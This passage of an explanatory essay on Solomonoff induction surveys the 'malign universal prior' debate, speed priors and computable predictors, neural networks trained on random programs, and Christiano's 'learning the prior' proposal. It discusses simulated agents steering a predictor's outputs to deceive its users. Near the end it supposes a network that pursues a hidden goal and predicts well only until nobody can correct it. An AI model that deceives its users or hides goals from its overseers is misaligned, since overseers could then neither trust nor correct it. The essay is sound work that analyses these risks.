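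Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, gives another reason to expect a small difference. Intelligent life fills the agents' universe, so the laws of that universe provide a short definition of intelligence. With that definition, a program can point to an inhabited planet and its predictor in few bits. The intended program's pointer therefore can't take many more bits than the laws of the agents' universe. If this is right, the 38,350-bit advantage in the table disappears, leaving a difference of perhaps a few dozen bits in either direction.

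The designers could also build a measure of importance into the predictor, which would remove the agents' special advantage. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* is pessimistic about this, because the designers would have to define importance correctly before they had a working predictor to help them.

Researchers and bloggers have developed the argument mostly in online posts, ten of which appear in the list *Malign Prior Arguments* (2026). The support for its steps is uneven:

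| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| A long running time does not reduce a program's weight | Follows from the definition of the prior |
| The agents' plan adds nothing to the program's text | An argument, valid if the laws produce such agents |
| Very short programs produce intelligent agents | Plausible from evolution on Earth, but nobody has exhibited one |
| Some of the agents would try to influence other universes | A guess about motives |
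| The agents' route is shorter than a direct search | A guess about constants, and the participants disagree about the sign |

### Why more rulings may not help

The agents copy the stored digits exactly, including typing errors, so with deterministic physics their program needs no extra bits as the record grows. The rule of thumb from the earlier comparison starts at 30 bits and needs 0.469 more per ruling. With the lengths in the first table, the malign hypothesis becomes shorter than the rule of thumb after about 3,450 rulings. The model of the librarian's mind and the two simulations of her universe never become as short as the malign hypothesis.

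Christiano's general argument is that the agents gain weight because they try to reproduce the true distribution of the records that matter to them. On average over those records, no predictor scores better than the true distribution, so the agents' share of the weight tends to rise until their predictions depart from it.

The limit of K mistakes still holds. The intended program is 40,000 bits long, so the limit allows 40,000 mistakes in all. Its posterior weight is about 2^(−38,350), so up to 38,350 of those mistakes could still be ahead. A departure eliminates the hypotheses that predicted it, but others may predict a departure at a later decision. Asking the librarian whenever the leading programs disagree would expose a departure only if the intended program were still one of them.

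Wyeth expects the malign hypotheses to lose weight eventually. A complete hypothesis has to determine when the agents depart from accurate prediction, either by specifying the moment in the program's text or by letting the agents choose it. In both cases, the moments with short descriptions run out as the record grows. But they run out extremely slowly, like the triggers of switching programs, so Wyeth accepts that the agents could influence predictions for many years, particularly around important events.

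### Guessing which channel is read

Cohen's main objection was that the agents cannot learn what their program prints. He considered a Turing machine that simulates their universe on its work tapes and writes its output on a separate tape, which has no effect on the work tapes. The agents might discover every rule of their physics and still have no evidence about the instructions for output. For every machine that prints a 1 in some situation, an equally short machine prints a 0 in the same situation.

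In one of his examples, the machine has 80 output instructions, and each may write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. That leaves 3⁸⁰ possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty that no amount of intelligence can reduce. A place that seems special to the inhabitants is no more likely to be the source of the output than any other.

Christiano replied that none of those 3⁸⁰ machines would print the librarian's file either. A program needs many more instructions to read a computer's memory, so the relevant comparison is among all the instructions that someone could add. He thought these would be far more likely to pick out something conspicuous, such as the highest-energy events in the universe, than the magnetic state of one hard drive on a moving planet. The agents could control many conspicuous things at once and ignore channels that nobody can control, though they would never find out whether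 this had worked.

Cohen's counting argument shows that the agents can't guess better than the true distribution of output channels allows. But Christiano's reply requires only that the channels they can control have more total weight than the one that reads the librarian's file. This seems plausible if the intended program has to give a full address, but it is much less clear when the agents' channels are compared with the direct search.

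Christiano and Cohen also disagreed about whether rational agents would try to influence their program's output. Christiano noted that if a civilisation has only a 1% chance of trying, the penalty is less than 7 bits. Cohen objected that rational agents don't act on random guesses. Offered a certain reward of 0.9 or a coin toss between 0 and 1, they would take the 0.9 rather than toss the coin and pretend to know the result. He added that agents who thought their simulation would end at the first wrong output would want to keep the output right, and guessed that only one in 32 of the civilisations that tried to influence their output would aim to deceive anyone. Christiano answered that agents who care about other universes will use the best strategy they can find, and that random guessing only sets a lower limit on how well they can do.

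A related objection is that the simplest channels start at the beginning of the universe, long before anyone could control them. A program that reads a later channel has to specify a starting time, but so does the intended program, because the librarian's file starts late in the history of her universe. A program could also wait for a marker that is very unlikely to occur by accident, which would leave the agents as much time as they wanted.

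### Rival manipulators and the cost of the attempt

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that civilisations may have reason to influence a prediction even when others would push it in different directions. If their efforts cancelled out, each would expect to gain nothing and none would try, but their influence need not be equal. A civilisation whose program is ten bits shorter than any rival's may dominate, and different civilisations may care about different decisions. Even 100 equally placed rivals could each try with a probability of 1%, so that each expects about a hundredth of the gains without a wasteful contest.

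Christiano added that the objection can't show that the prior is free of manipulation. If few civilisations were trying to manipulate it, the rewards for trying would be large. Those rewards become too small to be worth pursuing only when manipulators already hold most of the prior's weight. If their efforts cancelled out exactly, the predictor would give a waiver even odds rather than predict the librarian's ruling.

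The computing power that the simulations need is a more serious difficulty. The agents have to search through many universes, reconstruct the record in each one and work out which ruling they would prefer, and they could use that power for things they value in their own universe. The standard reply is that they need to do this work only once and can then send the results over many channels, and that some universes have far more computing power than others.

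Christiano conceded that sometimes only an exact simulation of history predicts the data well, and that such a simulation might take more computation than the agents could manage. The universal prior could then be harmless once the predictor had taken real data into account, but nobody could verify this, because a person reasoning about the prior couldn't check the history any better than the agents could.

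### A predictor that the agents cannot compute

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) raised a different problem in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* The agents live inside a program, so they can't compute the universal prior exactly or simulate anyone who uses it. They can only study people who use some approximation. But they influence the exact prior, and the argument leaves out how they could use what they learn about the approximation to decide what to write.

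Suppose that the approximation runs many programs, including the one that contains the agents. Their simulation of the predictor then contains a simulation of themselves, which contains another simulation of the predictor, and so on. Each level runs more slowly than the one above because it also has to simulate irrelevant galaxies. By the time the agents see the predictor read their output, that event is far in their own past. A practical approximation would also favor fast programs, and theirs is extremely slow. According to nostalgebraist, then, the agents can't reason about any predictor that they can influence.

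One commenter on that post replied that the agents can anticipate the predictor without running it. Someone competing with nine other experts to advise a government can guess how officials will choose between them without building a copy of the government. Exact idealisations are also a normal way to study real systems. nostalgebraist answered that idealisations sometimes fail completely. A fluid with a tiny amount of friction forms a thin layer around an aircraft wing that a frictionless fluid would not, and that layer matters a great deal. Small errors in simulations nested inside simulations might similarly change the whole result.

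The agents can avoid the problem more simply for the first question anyone asks the predictor. They can simulate the librarian's world up to that moment without computing any of the predictor's answers, because nobody has received one yet. After that, the answers affect what happens, so the agents have to allow for each possibility, which takes one bit for every yes-or-no answer they can't predict.

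Another proposal uses the reflective oracles described earlier, which avoid contradictions by giving random answers where necessary. For example, if the agents did the opposite of whatever the oracle predicted, the oracle's only consistent answer would be a coin toss. One participant concluded that any message sent this way would be noise. Another pointed out that if only two of 2¹⁰⁰ possible messages were consistent with the oracle's own predictions, the result would still carry 99 bits of information. Neither had a formal model, so it remains unknown whether the agents could send a message of their choice.

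### Refusing to be influenced

Some participants see the whole problem as one of decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs. If the predictor's users were certain never to act on a manipulated prediction, the agents would gain nothing from manipulation and wouldn't try it. Sensible users could protect themselves by adopting that policy, much as a person known never to pay blackmailers attracts fewer of them.

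The reply in the discussion of Wyeth's post is that a decision theory needs beliefs as inputs. A user of the predictor sees only that one option has a high probability of ending in disaster. The user can't tell from that probability whether agents in another universe produced it, and the suspicion that they might have is itself a belief that needs a source.

nostalgebraist suggested that the agents might restrain themselves. They too live inside some program and want to know which one, so a world in which everyone manipulates such predictions is worse for them as well. If they expect others to reason as they do, they may all leave the prior alone, and everyone could then use it safely. This requires the users and the would-be manipulators to be in similar positions. Agents who were sure that nobody could deceive them in return would have no such reason to hold back.

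In the table of bits, decision theory affects only the row for the agents' decision to try. It could add enough bits to that row to remove their advantage, but the probability of a waiver given the record is fixed, so the library can't change it by choosing a different policy.

### A simpler argument about simulations

Matolcsi (2024) argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the argument for malignity doesn't depend on the universal prior. His example is a superintelligent Oracle that honestly predicts what people will observe. Humanity is in a dispute with an alien civilisation and asks the Oracle whether humanity's President will approve of the outcome in ten years if humanity goes to war, and whether the President will approve if it gives in. On the ordinary evidence, war is the better choice.

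The Oracle infers that it is probably in a simulation, because moments like this are rare in reality but take little compute to simulate. The simulation's most likely purpose is to influence real Oracles that reason this way. Its creators probably have values closer to the aliens' than to humanity's, so they will show the Oracle a satisfied President if humanity gives in and a dissatisfied one if it fights. The Oracle therefore predicts that the President will be satisfied if humanity gives in, and a real Oracle with the same evidence makes the same prediction.

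Matolcsi identifies two mistakes in relying on this answer. The first is to assume that the people who consult the Oracle are as likely as the Oracle to be in a simulation. The probabilities may differ, because a simulator could save compute by simulating only the Oracle. A farmer on the border has much less reason than the Oracle to think that someone is simulating his life merely to influence it.

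He considers the other mistake more important: people asked for a probability when they needed one weighted by the stakes. Suppose there are a million simulated decisions for every real one, but the real one affects 10¹² times as much as each simulated one. A person who weighs the stakes will then act as if the decision were real, by a margin of a million to one. Nobody can apply this weighting to the universal predictor's output afterward, because the output is a single probability that already counts the malign hypotheses in full.

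Matolcsi uses the universal prior because an infinite universe may contain infinitely many real and simulated Oracles, in which case comparing their numbers makes no sense. The prior gives an Oracle more weight the shorter the description of its universe and its place within it. A single simulation at a place with a short description can therefore outweigh a million at places that are hard to describe.

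If Matolcsi is right, replacing the universal prior with another one would not solve the problem, since any predictor that gave significant weight to such simulations would be vulnerable to it. His version also avoids part of Cohen's objection, because the simulators directly control the Oracle's observations. But with the universal prior, a program still has to read those observations out of the simulators' universe, so the question of the channel still arises. Matolcsi thinks the issue probably doesn't matter in practice, at least in the medium term.

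### A predictor that does not expect to be one

Wyeth originally dismissed the malign-prior argument for a similar reason. He thought that if the universal prior gives a high probability to being in a simulation, then perhaps everyone should, and the agents aren't deceiving anybody.

He changed his mind because people who run a predictor know that their data come from a universe with a predictor in it, and that someone is feeding the data to that predictor, but the universal prior leaves this out. It gives such data no more weight than readings from the inside of a star. The intended program therefore needs extra bits in its address to specify that fact, while the agents avoid most of those bits because they look only for predictors. Wyeth compares the result to a bad argument for God's existence, in which someone marvels at being a conscious mind rather than a rock and concludes that a conscious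 creator must have wanted company.

In the discussion that led to his post, Wei Dai had proposed a version in which the agents live under the same laws of physics as the librarian and build physical copies of her planet, with hidden devices that can interfere at crucial moments. The two programs then share the laws of physics and differ only in the starting state and the pointer to the planet. Wei Dai argued that a trillion such copies would overwhelm the original. Wyeth disagrees that the number of copies brings a trillionfold gain, because picking out one copy among a trillion takes about 40 extra bits. All the copies together therefore weigh about as much as one copy would alone.

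Wyeth still finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but he doubts that all its conditions hold at once. The agents' universe has to be simple but produce intelligent life fairly early, since a very late moment may take many bits to specify. The agents have to care a great deal about universes they can never visit, and he suspects that caring this way is a philosophical mistake. They may also have to coordinate with similar agents they can't simulate. The librarian's universe has to be computable, and preferably simple. The predictor has to reason about the agents well enough for their efforts to affect its answers.

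He guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice. Any machine people could build would use an approximation to it, and he leaves open whether the argument applies to approximations.

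## Predictors that can be computed

Any predictor that a library could install would only approximate the universal prior. A program can approach M(x) from below, but a prediction is a ratio of two such estimates, which can rise or fall as slow programs finish. After a day of computing, the estimated probability of a waiver might be 90%, and nobody could tell whether another day would bring it down to 10%. A usable predictor must eventually stop and answer, and any program that always answers has a weakness that M doesn't have.

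### A librarian who does the opposite

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that for every computable predictor there is a computable sequence that it never learns. The philosopher Sven Neth gives the construction in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*. In the library version, the librarian has a copy of the predictor and runs it before each ruling. She waives the fine if the predictor gives a waiver a probability below one half, and charges it otherwise.

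The predictor never gives her actual ruling a probability above one half. It therefore gives her first 40 rulings a probability of at most 2⁻⁴⁰, and her infinite sequence of rulings a probability of zero. If it predicts the more likely ruling each time, and a waiver when both are equally likely, it is always wrong.

Yet the librarian's policy is an ordinary program, made up of the predictor and an instruction to do the opposite of what it predicts. If the predictor takes 5,000 bits and the instruction 50, M would make at most 5,050 mistakes on the same rulings. The construction also proves that M's predictions are not computable. If they were, a librarian could contradict M forever with a policy of some finite length K, but M makes at most K mistakes on such a policy.

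No real librarian makes decisions this way, but the construction shows that no computable predictor learns every computable policy. A predictor's designers therefore have to decide which policies it will learn.

### Two answers that undercut each other

Some critics worry that the universal prior depends on the choice of reference machine. Its defenders reply that the predictions converge as the record grows. When the objection is that M can't be computed, they reply that computable predictors can approximate it. Neth argues that defenders can't rely on both replies, because the computable approximations need not converge.

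The convergence result comes from a theorem in Bayesian statistics. If two predictors give probability zero to exactly the same events, their predictions about everything still to come converge with probability 1. Universal priors meet this condition because each dominates the others. Two computable predictors may not meet it, because each gives probability zero to the librarian who contradicts its own predictions but may give positive probability to the librarian who contradicts the other's.

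Suppose, for example, that the first predictor treats every ruling as a fair coin toss. The librarian who contradicts it charges every fine. The second predictor gives half its weight to the coin and half to the rule "charge every fine". After 40 charges, the second predictor gives odds of 2⁴⁰ to 1 that the librarian always charges, while the first still gives the next charge a probability of one half, however many came before.

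The first predictor is a poor approximation to M, but better ones have blind spots too. Neth also cites a 2018 result by Nielsen and Stewart that if one predictor gives a positive probability to something that another rules out, it must also give a positive probability to a future in which shared evidence drives the two towards the greatest possible disagreement. The two predictors might use different reference machines or approximate the same M by different methods, so agreeing on a programming language would not be enough to prevent such disagreement.

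One could accept only approximations that all rule out the same events, but they would then all exclude some computable policies in advance, and the universal prior was meant to avoid that kind of assumption. Someone could also say that their real probabilities are M's and that the approximation is only a tool for reporting them. Neth doubts that a person or machine can hold probabilities that nothing physical could compute.

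The dilemma is serious for anyone who wants a universal and objective prior, but less serious for the library's predictor. Two approximations will both converge on the librarian's real policy if each gives it some weight. Even with the universal prior, eventual convergence didn't determine what to predict after 40 rulings. The designers can still guarantee a limit on the predictor's mistakes if they assume something about the librarian, such as that her policy doesn't take long to run.

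### Charging for running time

In 2002 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the speed prior, which favors programs that are fast as well as short. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analysed it together with a variant of their own:

S(x) = sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x) over all programs p that print x,

where t(p, x) is the number of steps that p takes to print x. Doubling the running time costs a program as much weight as one extra bit of length.

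Schmidhuber's version runs all programs in phases. In phase i, a program of length ℓ gets 2^(i − ℓ) steps, and if it prints x in that time, it adds 2⁻ⁱ × 2^(−ℓ) to the total for x. A program that needs t steps to print x first succeeds around phase ℓ + log₂ t, so its weight is about 2^(−2ℓ)/t, which penalizes length twice.

Penalizing running time can change which consistent program gets the most weight. Suppose a 40,000-bit simulation of physics fits the record. By the earlier figures, the observable universe and its history contain about 10²⁴⁶ of the smallest units of space and time, so a simulation that updates each unit once takes 10²⁴⁶ steps. A model of the librarian's decisions takes 40,500 bits, including corrections for its errors, but only 10²⁰ steps.

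| Program | Length | log₂ of running time | Cost in the variant | Cost in Schmidhuber's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation of physics | 40,000 | 817 | 40,817 | 80,817 |
| Model of the decisions | 40,500 | 66 | 40,566 | 81,066 |

The universal prior gives the simulation 2⁵⁰⁰ times the model's weight. The variant gives the model 2²⁵¹ times the simulation's weight, so the predictor extends the record with a program that can take in a new request. Schmidhuber's version counts the model's extra length twice, which gives the simulation 2²⁴⁹ times the model's weight.

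Even for such an enormous computation, the running-time penalty shifts the comparison by only about 750 bits, far less than the recorder simulation's earlier lead over the mind model of about 10,400 bits after 500,000 rulings. Malign hypotheses could also survive the penalty, since even 10⁵⁰⁰ steps add only 1,661 bits. The penalty would be decisive if physics is much harder to simulate than assumed here. An ordinary computer that tracks the full quantum state of N two-state particles generally needs about 2ᴺ numbers, so the running time alone would add about N bits, or a million bits for a million particles.

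Switching programs are hardly affected, because switching adds little running time. "A, reversed from decision 41" runs almost as fast as A, so it keeps about 1/4,096 of A's weight. A program that changes its rule at the first request involving a telescope needs only a quick check of each request.

### What a speed prior can learn

The limit on mistakes now depends on the policy's running time as well as its length. If the librarian's policy has K bits and takes t steps to produce the record, its weight is 2^(−K)/t, and by the halving argument the predictor makes at most K + log₂ t mistakes. For a 30-bit policy that needs n² steps for n rulings, this limit rises very slowly, from about 50 mistakes in the first 1,000 rulings to about 70 in the first million.

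Filan and colleagues prove a version for noisy rulings. It requires that a program can estimate the true probabilities, up to a constant factor, in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps below some fixed power of the record's length. The variant's expected excess loss over someone who knows the true rule is then at most

2D + 2√(L·D),

where L is the informed person's expected loss and D grows in proportion to the logarithm of n. The bound for M has the same form, with the constant K ln 2 in place of D.

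Filan and colleagues prove a comparable result for Schmidhuber's version only for deterministic rulings. A program needs about one bit to encode each ruling that the librarian makes by tossing a coin, and Schmidhuber's version penalises the program twice for that bit. The same method of proof then gives a limit proportional to n, which is useless. They suspect that the stronger result is false for his version.

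Under the variant, ordinary rulings can also shift weight between programs that always give the same outputs. After n rulings, a program that needs n³ steps loses a factor of n in weight relative to one that needs n² steps, which is about 20 bits after a million rulings.

Speed priors are computable, but computing them takes too long to be practical. The first k phases of Schmidhuber's procedure take about k × 2^(k + 1) steps, and an irregular record of n rulings requires about 2n phases, ignoring smaller terms. Forty rulings would take about 2 × 10²⁶ steps, or six years on a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second. A hundred rulings would take about 6 × 10⁶² steps. The algorithm for the variant is far slower because its number of phases grows exponentially with n.

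If a fast program produces the record, Schmidhuber's version takes only polynomial time, although that time grows exponentially with the program's length. The variant takes exponential time even when a fast program produces the record.

Filan and colleagues use Putnam's construction to prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate either prior on all records. If one could, a librarian could contradict its every guess and still be following a polynomial-time policy. The predictor would then always be wrong, but the theorems limit it to a logarithmic number of mistakes on such policies. More generally, a predictor that learns every policy in such a class must lie outside the class. In 1989, the computer scientist Vladimir Vovk published an alternative that fixes limits on length and running time in advance. His predictor runs in polynomial time and learns every rule within those limits,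 but it is not guaranteed to learn a slightly slower rule.

### Networks trained on random programs

Most practical predictors are neural networks, which nobody builds by listing programs. One way to extend a record is to train a network on many other sequences and then show it the record. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *Learning Universal Predictors*, training networks on sequences printed by random programs.

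The network is given a program's output but not the program. To minimize its average error, it has to predict each next symbol by averaging the predictions of all programs consistent with the output so far, weighted by how often the sampling produces each one. With unlimited data, a large enough network and perfect training, the result would be a mixture like M, restricted to programs below some length and running time. Grau-Moya and colleagues call the assumptions about the network and its training unrealistic.

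Their programs used a language with seven instructions, and each had 200 memory cells and 1,000 steps to print up to 256 symbols. They trained five types of network in three sizes, with three random starting points each, for 500,000 rounds of 128 sequences. The largest transformer had six layers, which is tiny compared with the transformers behind current language models. They also trained networks on two other kinds of data and tested each network on sequences it had not seen.

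The clearest result came from sequences in which each symbol's probability depends on the few symbols before it. The best mixture for these sequences can be computed exactly, and the largest transformer and the largest LSTM (an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time) matched it. A network can therefore learn to average over hypotheses without anyone programming it to.

Larger networks were better at predicting the outputs of random programs, and all the networks beat the available benchmark. That benchmark was the code length implied by the program that produced each sequence, with redundant instructions removed. M's code length could be much lower because many programs print the same output, so nobody knows how close the networks came to M. The step limit also allowed only about four steps per symbol for the longest outputs, so none of the programs could run anything like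 a simulation of a person.

After training on sequences of 256 symbols, the transformers did poorly on sequences of 1,024, while the LSTMs did better. Grau-Moya and colleagues attribute this mainly to the way a transformer encodes each symbol's position. The 300th ruling would be beyond the lengths such a network was trained on, even if the librarian had changed nothing. Its predictions there would depend on its architecture, regardless of the length of the simplest program consistent with the record.

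They also took networks trained on random programs and tested them on 15 tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing a string. The transformers' accuracy rose slightly. To get more useful training data, they had sampled programs unevenly, which produced 137 times as many "interesting" ones. They prove that uneven sampling still gives a universal prior under mild conditions, including that every program keeps a positive probability. Within those conditions, designers can build their preferences into the sampling, as they can into the choice of machine.

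Others have since developed the method. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) uses a slightly different universal distribution and gives a theoretical argument that training on random computation is feasible. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) uses a similar minimal language, but a generator proposes the programs, and each program can read random input and so represents a probability rule.

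Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, trained a small transformer to execute random programs step by step, using a method that keeps its working memory small. The transformer then correctly ran human-written programs, including binary multiplication and a solver for logic puzzles. But it received each program as input, whereas someone who has only the librarian's record has to find the program first.

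### Whether language models approximate the universal prior

*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) claims to prove that training a language model approximates the universal prior. Its construction builds the trained network into the reference machine, so that text the network finds likely has a short program. This makes the result much weaker than it sounds, because one could build any computable predictor into a universal machine in the same way. The earlier machine, for example, had a built-in program for charging the next fine and was still universal.

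*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that good compression is only a weak test of Solomonoff induction. For example, a compressor that uses only digit frequencies needs about 3.3 bits per digit to encode a million digits of π, even though a short program can print them all. The paper favors estimating each output's probability directly, by running small programs systematically and counting how often the output appears, but this works only for small objects.

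The other way to use a network is to train it on the record itself. If all policies had equal weight, the odds for every new kind of request would be even, as with the 256 tables of rulings. A network that does better must therefore give some policies more weight than others. Grau-Moya and colleagues cite research by Mingard and others which indicates that networks are biased toward simple functions even before training, when their parameters are random.

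Such a preference would help to explain why a network extends a regular record in a regular way. It does not make the network a version of M, because "simple" here means simple for that network, and the preference need not halve a function's weight with each extra bit. A general preference for simple functions also does not determine which of two fairly simple rules the network will apply to the first telescope.

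### Letting people supply the prior

In 2020 Christiano argued that a network's built-in biases amount to the wrong prior, and that this could be dangerous. *Notes on Learning the Prior* examines his argument and the remedy he proposed. Suppose a supervisor can check a network's rulings on books but not its rulings on telescopes. "Rule as the librarian would" and "give the ruling the supervisor would like best" may fit the record equally well, and the second may be simpler for the network because it involves only things the supervisor can check. A network might also acquire some other goal, predict well while that serves the goal, and stop predicting well once nobody can correct the network.

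Christiano's remedy uses networks only to imitate people. Let Z be a set of notes about the librarian, perhaps a few pages long. The procedure has four steps:

1. People judge how plausible various notes are in themselves, and how probable each recorded ruling would be if the notes were true.
2. Networks learn to imitate both kinds of judgement, so that nobody has to read the whole record.
3. A search finds the Z with the highest value of log Prior(Z) + sum of log P(ruling | request, Z) over the record.
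4. People use these notes to rule on a random sample of the new requests, and a network learns from them to handle the rest.

With its signs reversed, the quantity in step 3 is a two-part description length in which a person's judgement of plausibility replaces the length of the program. For example, two notes might both fit all the rulings on books. One explains that the librarian is lenient towards people in hardship, and the other adds that she waives every fine on anything that isn't a book. In the earlier comparison, the choice of programming language could favor either of two such rules by 15 bits. A person who finds the second note a million times less plausible favors the first by 20 bits, based on what they know about librarians.

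That person's prejudices enter the prediction in the same way. The search also settles on a single best Z, so it may lose the protection that a mixture gives against many rivals that fail one at a time. Christiano wanted the notes to express uncertainty, for instance with a range for an unknown quantity, but *Notes on Learning the Prior* finds that the concrete versions all amount to choosing the most probable Z.

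With the random sample in step 4, people rather than the network apply what was learned from the old requests to the new ones. The sample doesn't protect against rare failures. If the network goes wrong on one request in 100,000, about 90% of samples of 10,000 will contain no such request. The new requests also have to be available in advance so that people can sample them.

The greatest difficulty is the size of Z. A network trained directly on a huge record can learn far more than a few pages can hold, so Christiano suggested notes as long as a library, which people would consult through other models that summarise them or debate what they imply. The researcher Beth Barnes said nobody had a version of the general approach "that actually seems like it would work". About a year after the proposal, Christiano concluded that Z would have to resemble the structure of the directly trained network.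 The researcher Geoffrey Irving later thought Z would probably end up being a network's weights.

People would then have to understand a trained network well enough to say how plausible its contents are. A person might need only a small part of Z to rule on one late telescope, but has to consider all of Z to judge how plausible it is.
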